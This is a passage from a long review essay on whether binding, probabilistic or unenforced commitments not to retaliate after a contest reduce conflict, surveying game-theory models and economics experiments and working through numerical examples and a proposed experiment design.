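When players could not see each other's weapons, only 3 of 29 pairs ended in a strike, and one of those strikes was a mistake. Sixteen pairs became unequal without knowing it, and all of them stayed peaceful. A chance of retaliation was enough to hold players back even when the opponent was too weak to retaliate. This suggests that a player whose commitment not to punish was hidden might keep some of the protection that an openly committed player would lose. That protection would depend on the opponent believing that retaliation was still possible,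 so it would shrink if nearly everybody was known to commit.

When one player started half a weapon ahead, which made a balance impossible, strikes occurred in 21 of 30 pairs. When players with the same imbalance could also bargain over AU$7 each round, strikes occurred in only 7 of 26 pairs. Peace was more valuable to these players because a strike ended the bargaining for good.

Fear of a future attack, and not only the opponent's inability to hit back, seems to have led many players to strike. Of the 21 strikes in the unequal pairs without trade, 15 came when the players were only half a weapon apart, so the weaker player could overtake with a single purchase. Seven of the nine pairs that stayed peaceful kept a gap of at least one and a half weapons. Nine of the strikes came in the first round, when no larger gap was possible, but the pattern still suggests fear. A commitment not to retaliate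 removes the deterrent without easing that fear, because the player who makes it can still attack first.

### Making a commitment visible

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, describes a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Once the seller knows about the bet, she can only accept $16,000 or lose the sale. If she doesn't know, the buyer has given up flexibility without gaining any bargaining advantage.

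Schelling also points out that such contracts are weak because the seller can offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer from the bet. A deposit that a player forfeits by punishing has the same weakness, since an angry loser could ask whoever holds it to give it back. The binding probability then depends on how likely the holder is to refuse.

The economist Kyle Bagwell showed in 1995 that a commitment can lose its value when others observe it imperfectly. In his model, one player moves first and the other sees that move with a small chance of error. If neither player randomizes, the first mover may lose the whole advantage of going first, because the second player expects a particular move and treats any other observation as an error. The first mover then gains nothing by choosing differently. Similarly, a player who was sure that nobody ever commits might dismiss an unclear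 sign that an opponent had committed.

Aquino, Gazzale and Jacobson (2015), in *When Do Punishment Institutions Work?*, tested the effect of letting players see a commitment to punish before they act. An employer offered a wage, and a worker then chose one of four effort levels. Higher effort cost the worker up to 18 points and earned the employer up to 90. In two of the versions, the employer fixed a punishment for each effort level before learning the worker's choice. The worker saw this schedule before choosing in one version and only afterwards in the other.

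Punishment raised effort only when workers saw the schedule in advance and each point of punishment took three points from them. Equally strong punishment did not raise effort if workers learned of it later. Weak punishment announced in advance reduced effort, largely because employers who could punish offered lower wages. The employers were committing to punish, so we cannot learn from the results how opponents respond to a promise of restraint. But the results do show that a binding plan can fail to influence someone who has not seen it, and that being able to threaten punishment changes a player's own behavior.

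### Commitments that may fail

A partly binding commitment leaves some of the threat of retaliation in place. Schelling called this kind of threat a "threat that leaves something to chance" and proposed that it could be more credible than a certain one, according to an article in War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal. A government that would never deliberately start a catastrophic war may still be able to create a risk of one.

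In the attack game, a commitment with p = 0.6 leaves a 20% chance of retaliation, which is just enough to stop the attack. Schelling's threats are believable because the threatener may lose control of events. With a partly binding commitment, however, the draw only gives the loser back the choice of whether to punish, so the remaining threat is believable only if the opponent expects a loser who isn't bound to want to punish.

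The possibility that commitments to tough demands will fail can make conflict more likely. In a 1982 model by the economist Vincent Crawford, bargainers make their demands before they learn how hard it will be to back down. Each may demand a lot, hoping the other will find it easier to give way, and they reach no deal if neither does.

Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008) reached a starker result, which Chlaß and Miettinen summarize: if commitments may fail and players can also wait, both try to claim everything in the only equilibrium. Claiming everything can win the whole prize if the opponent's commitment fails. If that commitment were certain to hold, claiming everything would lead only to stalemate, so it would be better to wait and accept what was left. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* notes that such clashes may be unavoidable when players can commit only before negotiations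 begin. If each commitment independently holds 80% of the time, bargaining breaks down in the 64% of cases where both hold.

More reliable commitments can also help. In *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, several players declare the smallest share they will accept, and each declaration binds with a given probability. If everyone must agree, an inefficient equilibrium always exists, and efficient ones exist only if declarations are likely enough to bind and there are few enough players.

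Two commitments not to punish are never incompatible in this way, because both players can keep them at once. The models are therefore a poor guide to how often such commitments would lead to conflict, but they show that the effect of reliability depends on what players commit to.

People may also be less aggressive with commitments than theory predicts. In Chlaß and Miettinen's bargaining experiment, commitments were certain to hold, and the 288 participants played sixteen rounds, always with a new partner. Responders who could commit demanded about 6.40 of the 12 euros on average, not the predicted 10. When both sides could commit at the same time, nearly everyone learned to claim 5 or 6 euros.

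By the last round, agreement was 21 percentage points more likely when responders could commit than in the game without commitments, and 26 points more likely when both sides could. Theory had predicted full agreement in all three versions. Chlaß and Miettinen think players may have reciprocated the other side's restraint, or cared about having equal opportunities. Either motive could also make opponents respond well to a commitment not to punish. But these bargainers had an obvious point to agree on, the equal split, which a contest with one winner lacks once the fight has begun.

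### Binding oneself alone

So far both players in the model have committed. If only one does, their stakes differ. A player's stake, A, is the gain from winning instead of losing, and B is the opponent's stake. The player wins with probability A / (A + B) and has an expected payoff of A³ / (A + B)², minus the expected cost C of retaliating.

At p = 0.8, the committed player still faces an unrestrained opponent and fights for 100 − 15 + 1 = 86 points. The opponent expects less retaliation and fights for 100 − 3 + 5 = 102. The committed player spends less, wins only 46% of the time, and ends up slightly worse off than if neither had committed.

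| Expected payoff of a player who is | Opponent not committed | Opponent committed |
|---|---|---|
| Not committed | 17.5 | 25.0 |
| Committed | 17.0 | 23.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players prefer 23.5 to 17.5 but each does better by not committing. The result depends on how efficient retaliation is. For small values of p, a player gains by committing alone only if the loser gives up more than half as much by retaliating as the winner loses. At the usual experimental ratio of three to one, the loser gives up only a third as much, so committing alone does not help.

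As Zhu and colleagues point out, a conditional commitment can solve such a dilemma. If each player is bound only when the other has also committed, neither risks ending up with 17.0, and the choice is between 17.5 and 23.5. Adam Kalai and colleagues proved a more general result in 2010. In two-player games with suitable conditional commitments, players can reach in equilibrium any feasible outcome that gives each of them at least what they could secure alone. Many of those outcomes are poor, so good agreements are possible but not guaranteed. Unconditional commitments don't guarantee good outcomes either. Chlaß and Miettinen cite work by Renou and by Bade and colleagues showing that when commitments are free, certain and permanent, every equilibrium of the original game can still occur.

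Hoffmann, Mihm and Weimann (2014), in *To Commit or not to Commit?*, found evidence that a one-sided concession can backfire. Their 360 participants bargained in pairs over contributions to a public good, without knowing each other's costs. One player proposed a payment from one side to the other, and if the second player accepted, both had to contribute. When the experimenters fixed the first player's contribution in advance, only 36% of offers succeeded, compared with 72% otherwise. A player who was already contributing had less to gain from a deal and could offer only money in return.

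This held in the version that required players to contribute nothing after a rejected offer. When players could choose how much to contribute, the gap shrank and was no longer statistically significant, but it became significant again when they could chat before bargaining. The experimenters imposed the commitment, so the second player had no reason to see it as a sign of good will. The second player might have responded more warmly to a commitment that a player had chosen.

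## Who opts in, and what opting in reveals

When players can decline a commitment, others can learn something about them from their choice. Suppose an experimenter offers players a commitment not to punish, and those who accept (the signers) retaliate less than those who decline. Three causes could explain this difference, and all of them can operate at once.

Three things could explain a difference in retaliation between players who sign the commitment and those who decline. The first is removal, where some signers wanted to punish but the commitment took away the option. The second is selection, where peaceable players signed and vengeful ones declined, so the signers would have retaliated less anyway. The third is the response to signing, since others may behave better towards a player who has visibly given up the option to punish, or worse towards one who has refused to. Removal and response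 change the amount of retaliation, while selection only affects which group the retaliators end up in.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical group of 100 players who have each just lost a contest, 60 never retaliate and the other 40 retaliate 80% of the time. With no commitment on offer, the group retaliates 32 times.

Now suppose the players can sign a binding commitment not to retaliate before the contest. All 60 peaceable players sign, since they give up nothing they want. Ten of the 40 vengeful players also sign, perhaps because they know they are prone to retaliate. The remaining 30 retaliate 80% of the time, or 24 times in total, so the commitment prevents 8 of the 32 retaliations that would have happened without it.

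Comparing signers with non-signers overstates the commitment's effect. Signers never retaliate, while 80% of non-signers do. But without the commitment, the 70 signers would have retaliated only 8 times, a rate of about 11%. So about 69 points of the 80-point gap existed before any agent signed, and the commitment added only about 11.

The commitment achieves little here because most of the players who sign it wouldn't have retaliated anyway. If the experimenter instead bound 70 players at random, the other 30 would include both types in the same proportions as the whole group and would retaliate only about 10 times.

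The calculation so far assumes that no agent reacts to whether another has signed. Suppose instead that 70% of the winners have signed, and that vengeful non-signers retaliate against them 60% of the time rather than 80%. Total retaliation then falls from 24 to about 20. But a refusal to sign might also provoke other agents. If non-signers retaliate 80% of the time against signers and every time against each other, the total rises to about 26.

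In this example, such provocation cannot cancel the whole benefit of a commitment that always binds, because only 30 players are still free to punish, and there were 32 punishments without a commitment. But if the commitment bound only 20% of the time and every non-signer retaliated after every loss, there would be about 36 retaliations, more than with no commitment.

### An experiment to separate the causes

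An experimenter could separate removal from response by assigning players at random to four versions of the game, or arms.

| Arm | Retaliation per 100 losses in the example |
|---|---|
| No commitment available | 32 |
| Commitment imposed on 70 random players | 10 |
| Optional commitment, choices kept secret | 24 |
| Optional commitment, choices visible | 20 to 26, depending on the response |

The difference in retaliation between the secret arm and the arm without commitments shows how much the commitment reduces retaliation when players choose whether to sign. The difference between the visible and secret arms shows how other players respond to signing, though imperfectly, because visibility may also change who signs. A vengeful player who wants to look friendly has a reason to sign in public but not in secret.

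In the imposed arm, opponents should also learn who is bound. The experimenter can then compare how opponents treat a player who chose to give up punishment with how they treat one who had no choice. If they treat both equally well, they are reacting to the player's inability to punish, not to any good will behind the choice.

Measuring selection requires knowing what signers would have done without the commitment. One method is to have everyone play a few contests before the commitment is mentioned, then check whether those who later sign were already retaliating less. Another is to use a commitment that sometimes fails at random, and have losers choose a punishment before they learn whether the commitment will hold.

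The experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 32% to 24% at the usual 5% significance level, each arm needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.32 × 0.68 + 0.24 × 0.76) / 0.08² ≈ 490 losers.

Each contest produces only one loser, so if every pair plays once, each arm needs about 980 participants and the four arms need almost 4,000. Detecting the further fall from 24% to 20% would take about 1,680 losers per arm. By comparison, Lacomba and colleagues had between 64 and 76 participants in each of their games.

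Having people play repeatedly helps less than one might expect because, in the example, most of the variation comes from differences between players. Observing the same person lose ten times mainly confirms which type they are, and an arm would still need about 370 players. The experimenter could also ask every participant in advance what they would do after losing, which would double the number of answers. But the contests of Lacomba and colleagues suggest people react more strongly to a take they have seen than to one they only expect, so these answers might understate retaliation.

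### Commitments between former competitors

Two experiments with people come close to a direct test. Both involve money burning, in which a player destroys part of another's earnings at little or no cost to themselves and for no material gain.

Jauernig, Uhl and Luetge, in *Voluntary agreements between competitors*, studied whether people who had competed would keep to a voluntary commitment afterwards. The commitment was publicly visible but unlikely to take effect, yet it substantially reduced conflict between the competitors. Participants turned on an opponent mainly because that opponent had refused to commit. Those who did commit tended to act accordingly, and participants generally did not use the commitment to make others feel falsely secure.

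The low probability limits how much of the reduction can come from removing the option to punish. If a commitment takes effect 20% of the time, it can block at most 20% of the harm its signers attempt, even if everyone signs. A substantial reduction therefore probably came in part from how others responded to signing, or from signers who felt obliged to keep their word even when the commitment did not take effect. Differences in who signs cannot explain a fall in total conflict, although they can explain why signing was a reliable sign of how a person would behave.

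Of the known experiments, this one comes closest to testing whether an optional, probabilistic commitment reduces retaliation. However, it was exploratory and tested only one, low probability of the commitment taking effect. The result does not show whether a higher probability would work better, or whether letting players choose the probability would make a difference.

*Spite and preemptive retaliation after tournaments* (Jauernig and Uhl, 2019) used a credible and visible commitment to find out why former contestants harm one another. If an opponent can still burn your money, you may burn theirs because you expect them to burn yours, which is called pre-emptive retaliation. If the opponent has given up that option, there is nothing to pre-empt, so harming them must have another motive, which the paper calls spite.

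Jauernig and Uhl found that participants harmed uncommitted opponents more often than committed ones, so committing brought some protection. But aggression against defenceless opponents was also important, and they concluded that voluntary commitments might reduce antisocial behavior after a competition but would not eliminate it.

According to another summary of the same experiment, conflict fell overall, but many participants did not use the commitment. When two uncommitted players met, there was more conflict than when no commitment was available. The explanation given is that both players had knowingly declined to commit. But selection could produce the same pattern. In the worked example, the average loser retaliates 32% of the time when there is no commitment, while a non-signer retaliates 80% of the time. A pair of non-signers would therefore look much more hostile than an average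 pair even if the offer had changed nobody's behavior. Showing that the refusal itself provoked people would require data on how the same players behaved before they could commit.

This problem has less effect on the comparison between committed and uncommitted opponents. As long as players are paired at random, peaceable and vengeful players are equally likely to face an opponent who has committed.

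In these experiments, former contestants could harm each other, so each had a reason to act out of fear of the other. In the four-stage game only the loser can punish, so the loser has no such fear that a winner's commitment could relieve. The aggression against defenceless opponents is therefore the more relevant finding. Some of what Jauernig and Uhl call spite could also be retaliation as defined here, if some of the attackers were losers responding to their defeat.

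### How people treat someone who is harmless

Whether commitments bring out better behavior in others depends on how much harm is pre-emptive. Staněk, Krčál and Čellárová (2025) measured this with 300 students in *Money burning is driven by reciprocity rather than spite*. Each had 60 Czech crowns and could burn 30 of a partner's crowns at no cost. Participants also said what they would do if the partner had burned money and if the partner had not. In another part, they had only 30 crowns and could burn money belonging to an inactive partner who had 60.

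In these choices, about 45% of participants never burned money. Another 45% burned money only in response to a partner who had burned money, and left the richer inactive partner alone. About 6% also burned the inactive partner's money, apparently to even out the payoffs, and 1.7% burned money in every situation. The remaining 2% made inconsistent choices.

If these proportions applied after a contest, a visible and reliable commitment could work well, because nearly half of the participants were willing to harm a hostile partner but not a peaceful one. Staněk and colleagues similarly conclude that people trying to reduce such harm should make others less likely to expect it. Their results seem to conflict with the large role that Jauernig and Uhl found for spite, but the setting may explain part of the difference. Staněk and colleagues had participants play a separate competitive or cooperative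 game beforehand and found that the type of game made no difference, whereas Jauernig and Uhl studied aggression between former contestants.

Like a winner in the four-stage game, the inactive partner is richer and cannot hit back. Fewer than one in ten participants were of a type that would burn this partner's money, even for free. In Lacomba and colleagues' contests between strangers, 20% to 30% of losers destroyed everything. The games differ in many ways, but the contrast suggests that losing to someone who then takes your product provokes people more than just having less.

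Other experiments have varied whether the target can strike. Jeon and Mago (2026), in *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making*, reviewed games in which players can destroy each other's money without material gain. In an experiment by Simunovic and colleagues, about half of participants attacked when both sides could attack, but only 4% did when the other side could not. When players could defend themselves instead, most of those who had previously attacked chose to defend. In the first-strike game by Abbink and de Haan, nobody struck an opponent who could not strike.

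In two other, less reassuring studies in the review, Kessler and colleagues found that 15.5% of participants destroyed a defenceless person's money, and Chowdhury and colleagues found that 11% did. Jeon and Mago take these results as evidence that some people enjoy causing harm. Even at those rates, most people leave a harmless stranger alone when they have nothing to gain.

In the arms-race experiment by Abbink, Dong and Huang, the better-armed players who attacked still had reason to fear that their opponents would catch up, which may explain the apparent conflict with these results. A commitment that lapses after one contest might leave players with the same fear, while a lasting one would resemble the games where only one side can ever strike. Neither kind of commitment protects a player from an opponent who attacks for profit.

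In every game Jeon and Mago compare on this point, the rules made the target harmless. Nobody chose to disarm, so the results cannot show whether people reward that choice.

### Giving up a threat by choice

A trust experiment by the economists Ernst Fehr and Bettina Rockenbach, published in 2003, comes closer to testing that. An investor sent money to a trustee and asked for a particular amount back. The experimenters tripled the money sent, and the trustee decided how much to return. In one version, the investor could choose whether to attach a fine for returning less than the requested amount, and the trustee learned of that choice before deciding.

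Trustees returned the most when the investor could have used the fine and chose not to. They returned less when no fine was available, and least when the investor imposed one. Trustees faced no fine in either of the first two cases, so the difference between those cases suggests that trustees were responding to the investor's choice. Some of the difference may instead reflect selection among investors, since those who declined the fine may also have sent more money or asked for less.

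In the trust game, the fine was a threat to enforce a request, and giving it up showed trust. A threat to retaliate after losing a fair contest does not enforce a request. An opponent might see giving up that threat as kindness, or as what any decent player should do. The trustee also had an obvious way to return the favor, which was to share the surplus. In a contest, the equivalent would be to fight less hard for the prize and risk losing it.

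### Paying to opt in

If signing costs nothing, an opponent may reasonably doubt that it means much. *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution* (Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues, 2013) tested whether a price makes opting in more meaningful. In the experiment, 198 students each played thirty rounds with the same partner. In each round, the two could let a coin flip decide who received a prize of 100 francs, the experiment's currency. The round ended if both accepted the result; otherwise, they fought a lottery contest for the prize.

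The loser of the coin flip could refuse to accept the result. A selfish loser would always refuse, because the contest had an expected payoff of 25 francs and accepting the result paid nothing. In one version the experimenters imposed the flip, so both players always saw the result. In the other two, both players had to opt in first. Opting in was free in one of these, and in the other each player paid 5 francs if both opted in. The table covers rounds 5 to 29.

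| | Imposed | Optional and free | Optional and costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players opted in | all rounds | 71% | 26% |
| Both accepted the flip, once they had seen it | 54% | 58% | 76% |
| Loser accepted the flip | 58% | 61% | 78% |
| Rounds settled without a contest | 54% | 41% | 20% |
| Spending per player in a contest | 28.6 | 24.6 | 18.6 |
| Average payoff per player | 37.0 | 35.5 | 33.5 |

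Players who paid to see the flip were much more likely to accept it, but few pairs paid, so the costly version settled the fewest rounds without a contest. An experimenter who looked only at the pairs that opted in would wrongly pick it as the best of the three versions. The difference between the imposed and free versions was not statistically significant.

Selection alone could account for the high acceptance rate. When the coin flip was imposed on pairs, they settled 54% of rounds. The 20% of rounds that pairs settled in the costly version could all have come from people who would have settled anyway.

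Kimbrough and colleagues think that self-selection played a role and that paying also sent a believable signal of willingness to cooperate, which encouraged the partner to accept the flip. The free version did not reliably raise acceptance, which counts against another explanation they considered, that people accept a procedure more readily because they chose it. They could not rule out fear of an angry partner or the wish to justify money already spent, though they found the latter implausible because the contest was worth more than the 5 francs.

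Pairs that declined a costly option were not necessarily hostile. In the costly version, pairs that opted in for more than half the rounds earned 85 francs per round between them. Pairs that opted in less often earned 50, but those that never did earned 73. Five of the pairs that never opted in averaged over 90 francs, more than they could have earned by paying for the coin flip every time. These five still fought in every round but spent very little on it. Kimbrough and colleagues suggest that the unused option may have helped them settle on low spending.

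Opting in to this experiment's mechanism was quite different from committing not to retaliate. It only led to a proposal that either player could reject, which corresponds to a binding probability of p = 0. It also called for restraint before the fight rather than after it. Because partners stayed together for thirty rounds, a player could accept a loss in one round in the hope of favorable treatment later.

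A price might also have a different effect on a commitment not to punish. In the worked example, the 60 peaceable players gain nothing from being bound unless others treat them better for it, so a fee could deter them from signing. The ten vengeful players who sign to control their temper have more reason to pay. If only those ten signed, the commitment would still prevent the same 8 retaliations, but opponents might take signing as evidence of a bad temper.

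### Letting a vote decide

Individual opt-in lets the people most likely to retaliate decline. A vote avoids this problem because the result also binds those who voted against it. Ertan, Page and Putterman let groups in a public goods game choose their own limits on punishment (*Can Endogenously Chosen Institutions Mitigate the Free-Rider Problem and Reduce Perverse Punishment?*).

In the experiment, 160 students played thirty rounds in groups of four. In each round, a member had 10 experimental dollars and could put some or all of it into a group account, which paid every member 40 cents for each dollar contributed. When the rules allowed punishment, a member could spend 25 cents to take a dollar from another member. Members did not learn who had punished them.

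Each group held separate votes on whether to allow punishment of members who contributed less than the group average, exactly the average, and more than the average. A proposal passed only if more members voted for it than against it. Half of the groups first played three rounds without punishment and three with unrestricted punishment, and then voted three times. The other half voted five times, starting before the first round.

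None of the 160 group votes allowed punishment of above-average contributors. Some members did vote for it, and low contributors were more likely than others to do so. Most groups eventually allowed punishment of low contributors, while a minority never allowed any punishment.

The ban on punishing high contributors mattered because, in earlier experiments that Ertan and colleagues reviewed, about 20% or more of punishment fell on above-average contributors. Some of it may have been blind revenge by people guessing who had punished them. Ertan and colleagues also estimated from earlier data that punishing a group's highest contributor substantially reduced what that person gave in the next round.

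Groups that allowed punishment only of low contributors had the highest contributions and efficiency. Unrestricted punishment led to higher contributions than a complete ban, but lower efficiency, because of what members lost to punishment. However, groups played under the selective rule only if they had voted for it, so part of their success may reflect the kind of group that chose it. This is the same selection problem as before, but between groups instead of individuals.

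These votes concerned what a target had contributed, not whether the punisher was retaliating, and nobody had won or lost a contest. If a group allowed members to punish low contributors, a member could still do so out of revenge. The closest parallel to a fair winner is the high contributor, who has done nothing wrong but may still anger someone. Groups consistently protected high contributors when they set the rules in advance.

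The voting rule could make a large difference in the four-stage game. Suppose each pair in the worked example votes on whether to allow punishment, a tie means no punishment, and only players who would have signed the commitment vote against punishment. Punishment is then allowed only if both players vote for it, which happens in 9% of pairs. Losers in those pairs retaliate 80% of the time, so there are about 7 retaliations per 100 contests, compared with 24 when each player can bind only themselves.

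A conditional commitment, which binds each player only if both sign, prevents less retaliation. If the same people sign as before, about 26 retaliations remain, because a vengeful signer can still punish any winner who declined to sign. The vote prevents more retaliation because it stops players who would have refused to sign from punishing, but for those players the commitment is no longer optional.

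## Promises not to punish that nothing enforces

In the experiment by Jauernig and colleagues, a commitment that seldom took effect still reduced conflict. An unenforced promise not to punish has a binding probability of p = 0, so it can reduce retaliation only by changing what the loser wants to do or how the opponent behaves.

### When a costless message can inform

In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a listener can learn from someone who loses nothing by lying. In their standard example, the sender knows a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the receiver wants to choose an action equal to that number. The sender wants a slightly higher action. If the difference is 0.1, the sender can credibly say only whether the number is above or below 0.3. If the difference is 0.25 or more, the receiver learns nothing. If senders who know different things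 all want the same response, they will all send the same message.

In a 1996 survey of cheap talk, Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin distinguished two properties of a statement about one's own plans. Such a statement is self-committing if the sender wants to carry out the plan once the listener believes it, and self-signaling if the sender wants the listener to believe it only when it is true.

Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that a self-committing message may still be worthless. In his example, two players each choose between cooperating and playing safe. They get 9 each if both cooperate and 7 each if both play safe. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 8. "I will cooperate" is self-committing because, if the listener believes it and cooperates, the sender gets 9 by cooperating and 8 by playing safe. But a player who plans to play safe also wants the other to cooperate,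 because that yields 8 instead of 7. Such a player would send the same message, so the listener learns nothing from it.

When nothing enforces it, the promise "I will not retaliate" does not reveal what the sender plans to do, because selfish and angry players have the same reasons to make it or withhold it. A selfish player would keep the promise because punishing costs money, while an angry player might break it. If the opponent might otherwise attack out of fear, or would respond to good will, both kinds of player want the opponent to believe the promise. If the player and the opponent have to fight anyway, an opponent who expects no retaliation fights harder, so both kinds of player would rather seem vengeful.

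Players may also break a sincere promise not to retaliate because they misjudge how likely they are to punish. In the experiment by Dufwenberg and colleagues, participants estimated in each round how likely they were to punish a partner who treated them badly. A line fitted to their answers implies that people who put the chance at zero still punished about 13% of the time when treated badly.

### Why people keep their word

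Aumann's objection is weaker if people dislike breaking promises. They may dislike it no matter who heard the promise, or they may feel guilty about disappointing someone who expected them to keep it. Guilt seems the less reliable of the two at preventing retaliation, because an angry loser may want the winner to be disappointed.

Vanberg (2008), in *Why do people keep their promises*, tried to separate these motives. Players decided how much a partner would earn, and some were paired with a partner who had received a promise from somebody else. These partners also had raised expectations, but another person's promise did not make the players more generous. Vanberg concluded that people value keeping their own promises as an end in itself.

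In *Promises as Commitments*, Ismayilov and Potters (2012) separated the motives by delivering only half of the messages. Their 216 participants played a trust game in pairs. If the first player opted out, both got 5 euros. If the first player opted in, the second could either keep 14 euros and leave the first nothing, or take 10 euros and give the first a five-in-six chance of 12. The second player wrote the first a message before the game and, before choosing, learned whether it would be delivered. The table shows how many second players chose the cooperative option.

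| | Message delivered | Message not delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Promised to cooperate | 59% (20 of 34) | 39% (14 of 36) |
| Made no promise | 45% (9 of 20) | 11% (2 of 18) |

Players who had made a promise cooperated more often even when the message never arrived, although they did not think their partners expected more of them. Ismayilov and Potters first took this as evidence that people keep their word for its own sake. They then ran a control treatment in which players could send messages but not promises, and average cooperation did not fall. In the revised version, *Why do promises affect trustworthiness, or do they?* (2016), they concluded that cooperative people are more likely to make promises, and that promises do not make people trustworthy.

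This is the same selection effect, with a promise in place of a binding commitment. It is a weaker objection to Vanberg's experiment, because chance decided whether a player who had promised faced the person who received that promise. The evidence therefore leaves open how much a promise changes the behavior of the person who makes it.

A promise that nothing enforces can still be informative if peaceable people make it more often. In the 2012 experiment, first players opted in 76% of the time after a promise, 55% after a message without one and 31% when no message arrived. Only 65% of second players made a promise, whereas all of them should have if promises were pure cheap talk, since promising cost nothing and encouraged trust.

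That information can disappear if someone asks for the promise. In *Elicited vs. voluntary promises* (Ismayilov and Potters, 2017), first players could request a promise from second players. Most did, and nearly all second players then promised. First players trusted these promises more than volunteered ones, but the people who made them were no more trustworthy. Prompting everybody to promise not to retaliate might therefore increase opponents' trust without reducing retaliation by losers.

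### Promises in a game with punishment

Dufwenberg and colleagues studied promises in a game where the recipient could punish the other player for breaking one. Their 200 participants played twenty rounds in fixed roles, with a randomly chosen partner each round. An investor could keep $5, leaving the partner with $5, or invest it and double the total to $20. The partner then chose whether to share or take more. If the partner took more, the investor could accept a small amount, between $1 and $5 depending on the round, or give it up and leave both players with nothing.

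In ten of the rounds, the partner could first send the investor a message of up to 140 characters. The investor invested and the partner shared in 60% of the rounds with messages and 47% of those without, and the pair's combined earnings rose from $15.43 to $16.41 with messages. The gap was wider in the first ten rounds, at 59% with messages and 35% without. Players who began with messages kept cooperating after the messages stopped, so the comparison over all twenty rounds probably understates the effect.

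Rounds with messages ended in punishment 8.2% of the time, compared with 9.7% for rounds without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Punishment depended much more on whether the message contained a promise.

| | Partner promised to share | Partner made no such promise |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 320 | 680 |
| Investor invested | 93% | 75% |
| Partner shared, if the investor invested | 95% | 63% |
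| Investor punished, if the partner took | 67% (10 of 15) | 38% (72 of 189) |
| Rounds that ended in punishment | 3% | 11% |

Investors punished broken promises more often than other takes, but partners broke so few promises that punishment was rarer overall. However, partners chose whether to promise, and those who already meant to share had more reason to promise. The higher punishment rate after broken promises is based on only 15 cases. The difference is significant if each choice counts separately (p = 0.030), but less clearly so if the comparison is made participant by participant (p = 0.068).

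The theory behind the experiment explains how a promise could increase punishment. Frustration is the gap between the payoff a player expected and the best one still available. Suppose sharing gives the investor $12, while accepting a take leaves the investor $2 and the partner $18. An investor who thinks the partner will share with probability q, and who plans to accept a take, expects

12q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 10q dollars.

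After a take, the best available payoff is $2, so frustration is 10q. The model multiplies this by the investor's sensitivity to anger, θ, and by the partner's payoff. Accepting is worth 2 − θ × 10q × 18, while punishing is worth zero, so the investor punishes if θ is greater than 1 / (90q). If a promise raises q from 0.5 to 1, that threshold falls from about 0.022 to 0.011, so half as much sensitivity to anger is enough to make the investor punish.

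The data fit this account only loosely. Investors who were more confident that the other player would share were more likely to punish taking, as the model predicts. Once the analysis controls for that confidence, the promise itself has no clear effect, but the estimate is very imprecise because few promises were broken. The link between confidence and punishment also becomes uncertain when the analysis compares the same person across rounds.

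These promises were to share money, and the investor's ability to punish gave partners a reason to keep them. Dufwenberg and colleagues note that the 95% rate of promise-keeping was much higher than in comparable games without punishment. In the four-stage game, nobody can punish a loser who breaks a promise not to retaliate, so the rate there is probably below 95%.

### When a broken promise adds a grievance

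If winners can strike back, a broken promise not to retaliate may provoke more conflict than retaliation without a promise. In the earlier contest, half of losers retaliate, and each takes 30 points from the winner. A winner who knows these odds expects to lose 15 points on average, so being punished leaves them 15 points worse off than they expected. A winner who fully believed a promise expected to lose nothing, so the same punishment leaves them 30 points worse off than they expected. Under the frustration model, this larger shortfall means the broken promise doubles the reason for anger.

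However, people do not resent every broken promise. In *Retaliation, Remedies, and Contracts* (Mittlaender and Buskens, 2019), 160 participants traded as buyers and sellers, with a new partner each time. A normal trade earned each side 10 points. In some rounds, the seller's costs rose or another customer offered a better price, and the seller could then refuse to trade. The buyer could spend 2 points to take 10 from a seller who refused.

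In one version, the two sides made no promises. In another, they could exchange promises to trade, and in a third the buyer could also claim 10 points in damages for a broken promise. The table shows how often buyers retaliated in three of the situations that arose.

| What the seller gained by refusing | No promise | Promise | Promise with damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 extra points from another customer | 31% | 58% | 12% |
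| 15 extra points from another customer | 30% | 49% | 23% |
| Avoided a loss of 15 points | 21% | 17% | 20% |

Breaking a promise provoked extra retaliation when the seller profited from doing so, but not when it spared the seller a large loss. The buyer missed out on the same 10 points in every case. Mittlaender and Buskens concluded that buyers were reacting to an unfair division of the gains, not to the broken promise alone.

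Damages removed much of the retaliation against sellers who had profited, but they also changed who ended up with more. A seller who earned 15 points elsewhere and paid 10 in damages kept 5, while the buyer received 10. A seller with the better outside offer still kept 15 after paying damages. Buyers may have retaliated less because they had recovered their loss or because the gap had narrowed. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

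A loser who breaks a promise not to retaliate makes no profit from it. If each player spent 25 points on a prize of 100, the winner is up 75 points and the loser is down 25. After the loser spends 10 points to take 30 from the winner, the winner is up 45 and the loser is down 35. The winner is still far ahead, so the unfairness that angered the buyers is missing. But the winner loses points already won, while the buyers only missed a gain they had hoped for. We cannot tell from the experiment which difference matters more.

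If winners reacted like those buyers, a rough calculation suggests that a promise would have to prevent at least a sixth of first retaliations to avoid increasing the total. Suppose 32 of 100 losers retaliate without a promise and 31% of the punished winners strike back once, for a total of about 42 acts of retaliation. If every loser promises not to retaliate, and winners strike back against 58% of those who break the promise, the total falls only if fewer than about 27 losers retaliate. The punishment rates in the investment game, 38% without a promise and 67% after a broken one, give almost the same threshold.

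Full compensation would avoid this problem, but it would turn the promise into a commitment. A loser who spent 10 points to take 30 from the winner would have to give the 30 back, so the winner would lose nothing and the punishment would be pointless.

Bystanders may also resent a broken promise. Stone and Stremitzer (2019), in *Norm-Based Enforcement of Promises*, asked 1,200 online participants to imagine watching one business partner exploit another and to rate how likely they were to punish the offender if doing so would leave them worse off. They gave higher ratings if the offender had promised to cooperate than if the offender had only stated a plan to cooperate and declined to promise. The promise mattered more when the victim had invested more in the relationship. Everyone might have been less willing to punish if it had really left them worse off, but the comparison suggests that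 breaking "I promise not to retaliate" would cause more resentment than breaking "I don't plan to."

### Talking when the punished can hit back

Messages other than promises might also limit a feud. In *Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners*, Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues (2016) let players say what others should contribute or comment when they retaliated. The 192 students played thirty rounds of a public goods game in groups of four, with fixed identity numbers so that members could follow one another's behavior.

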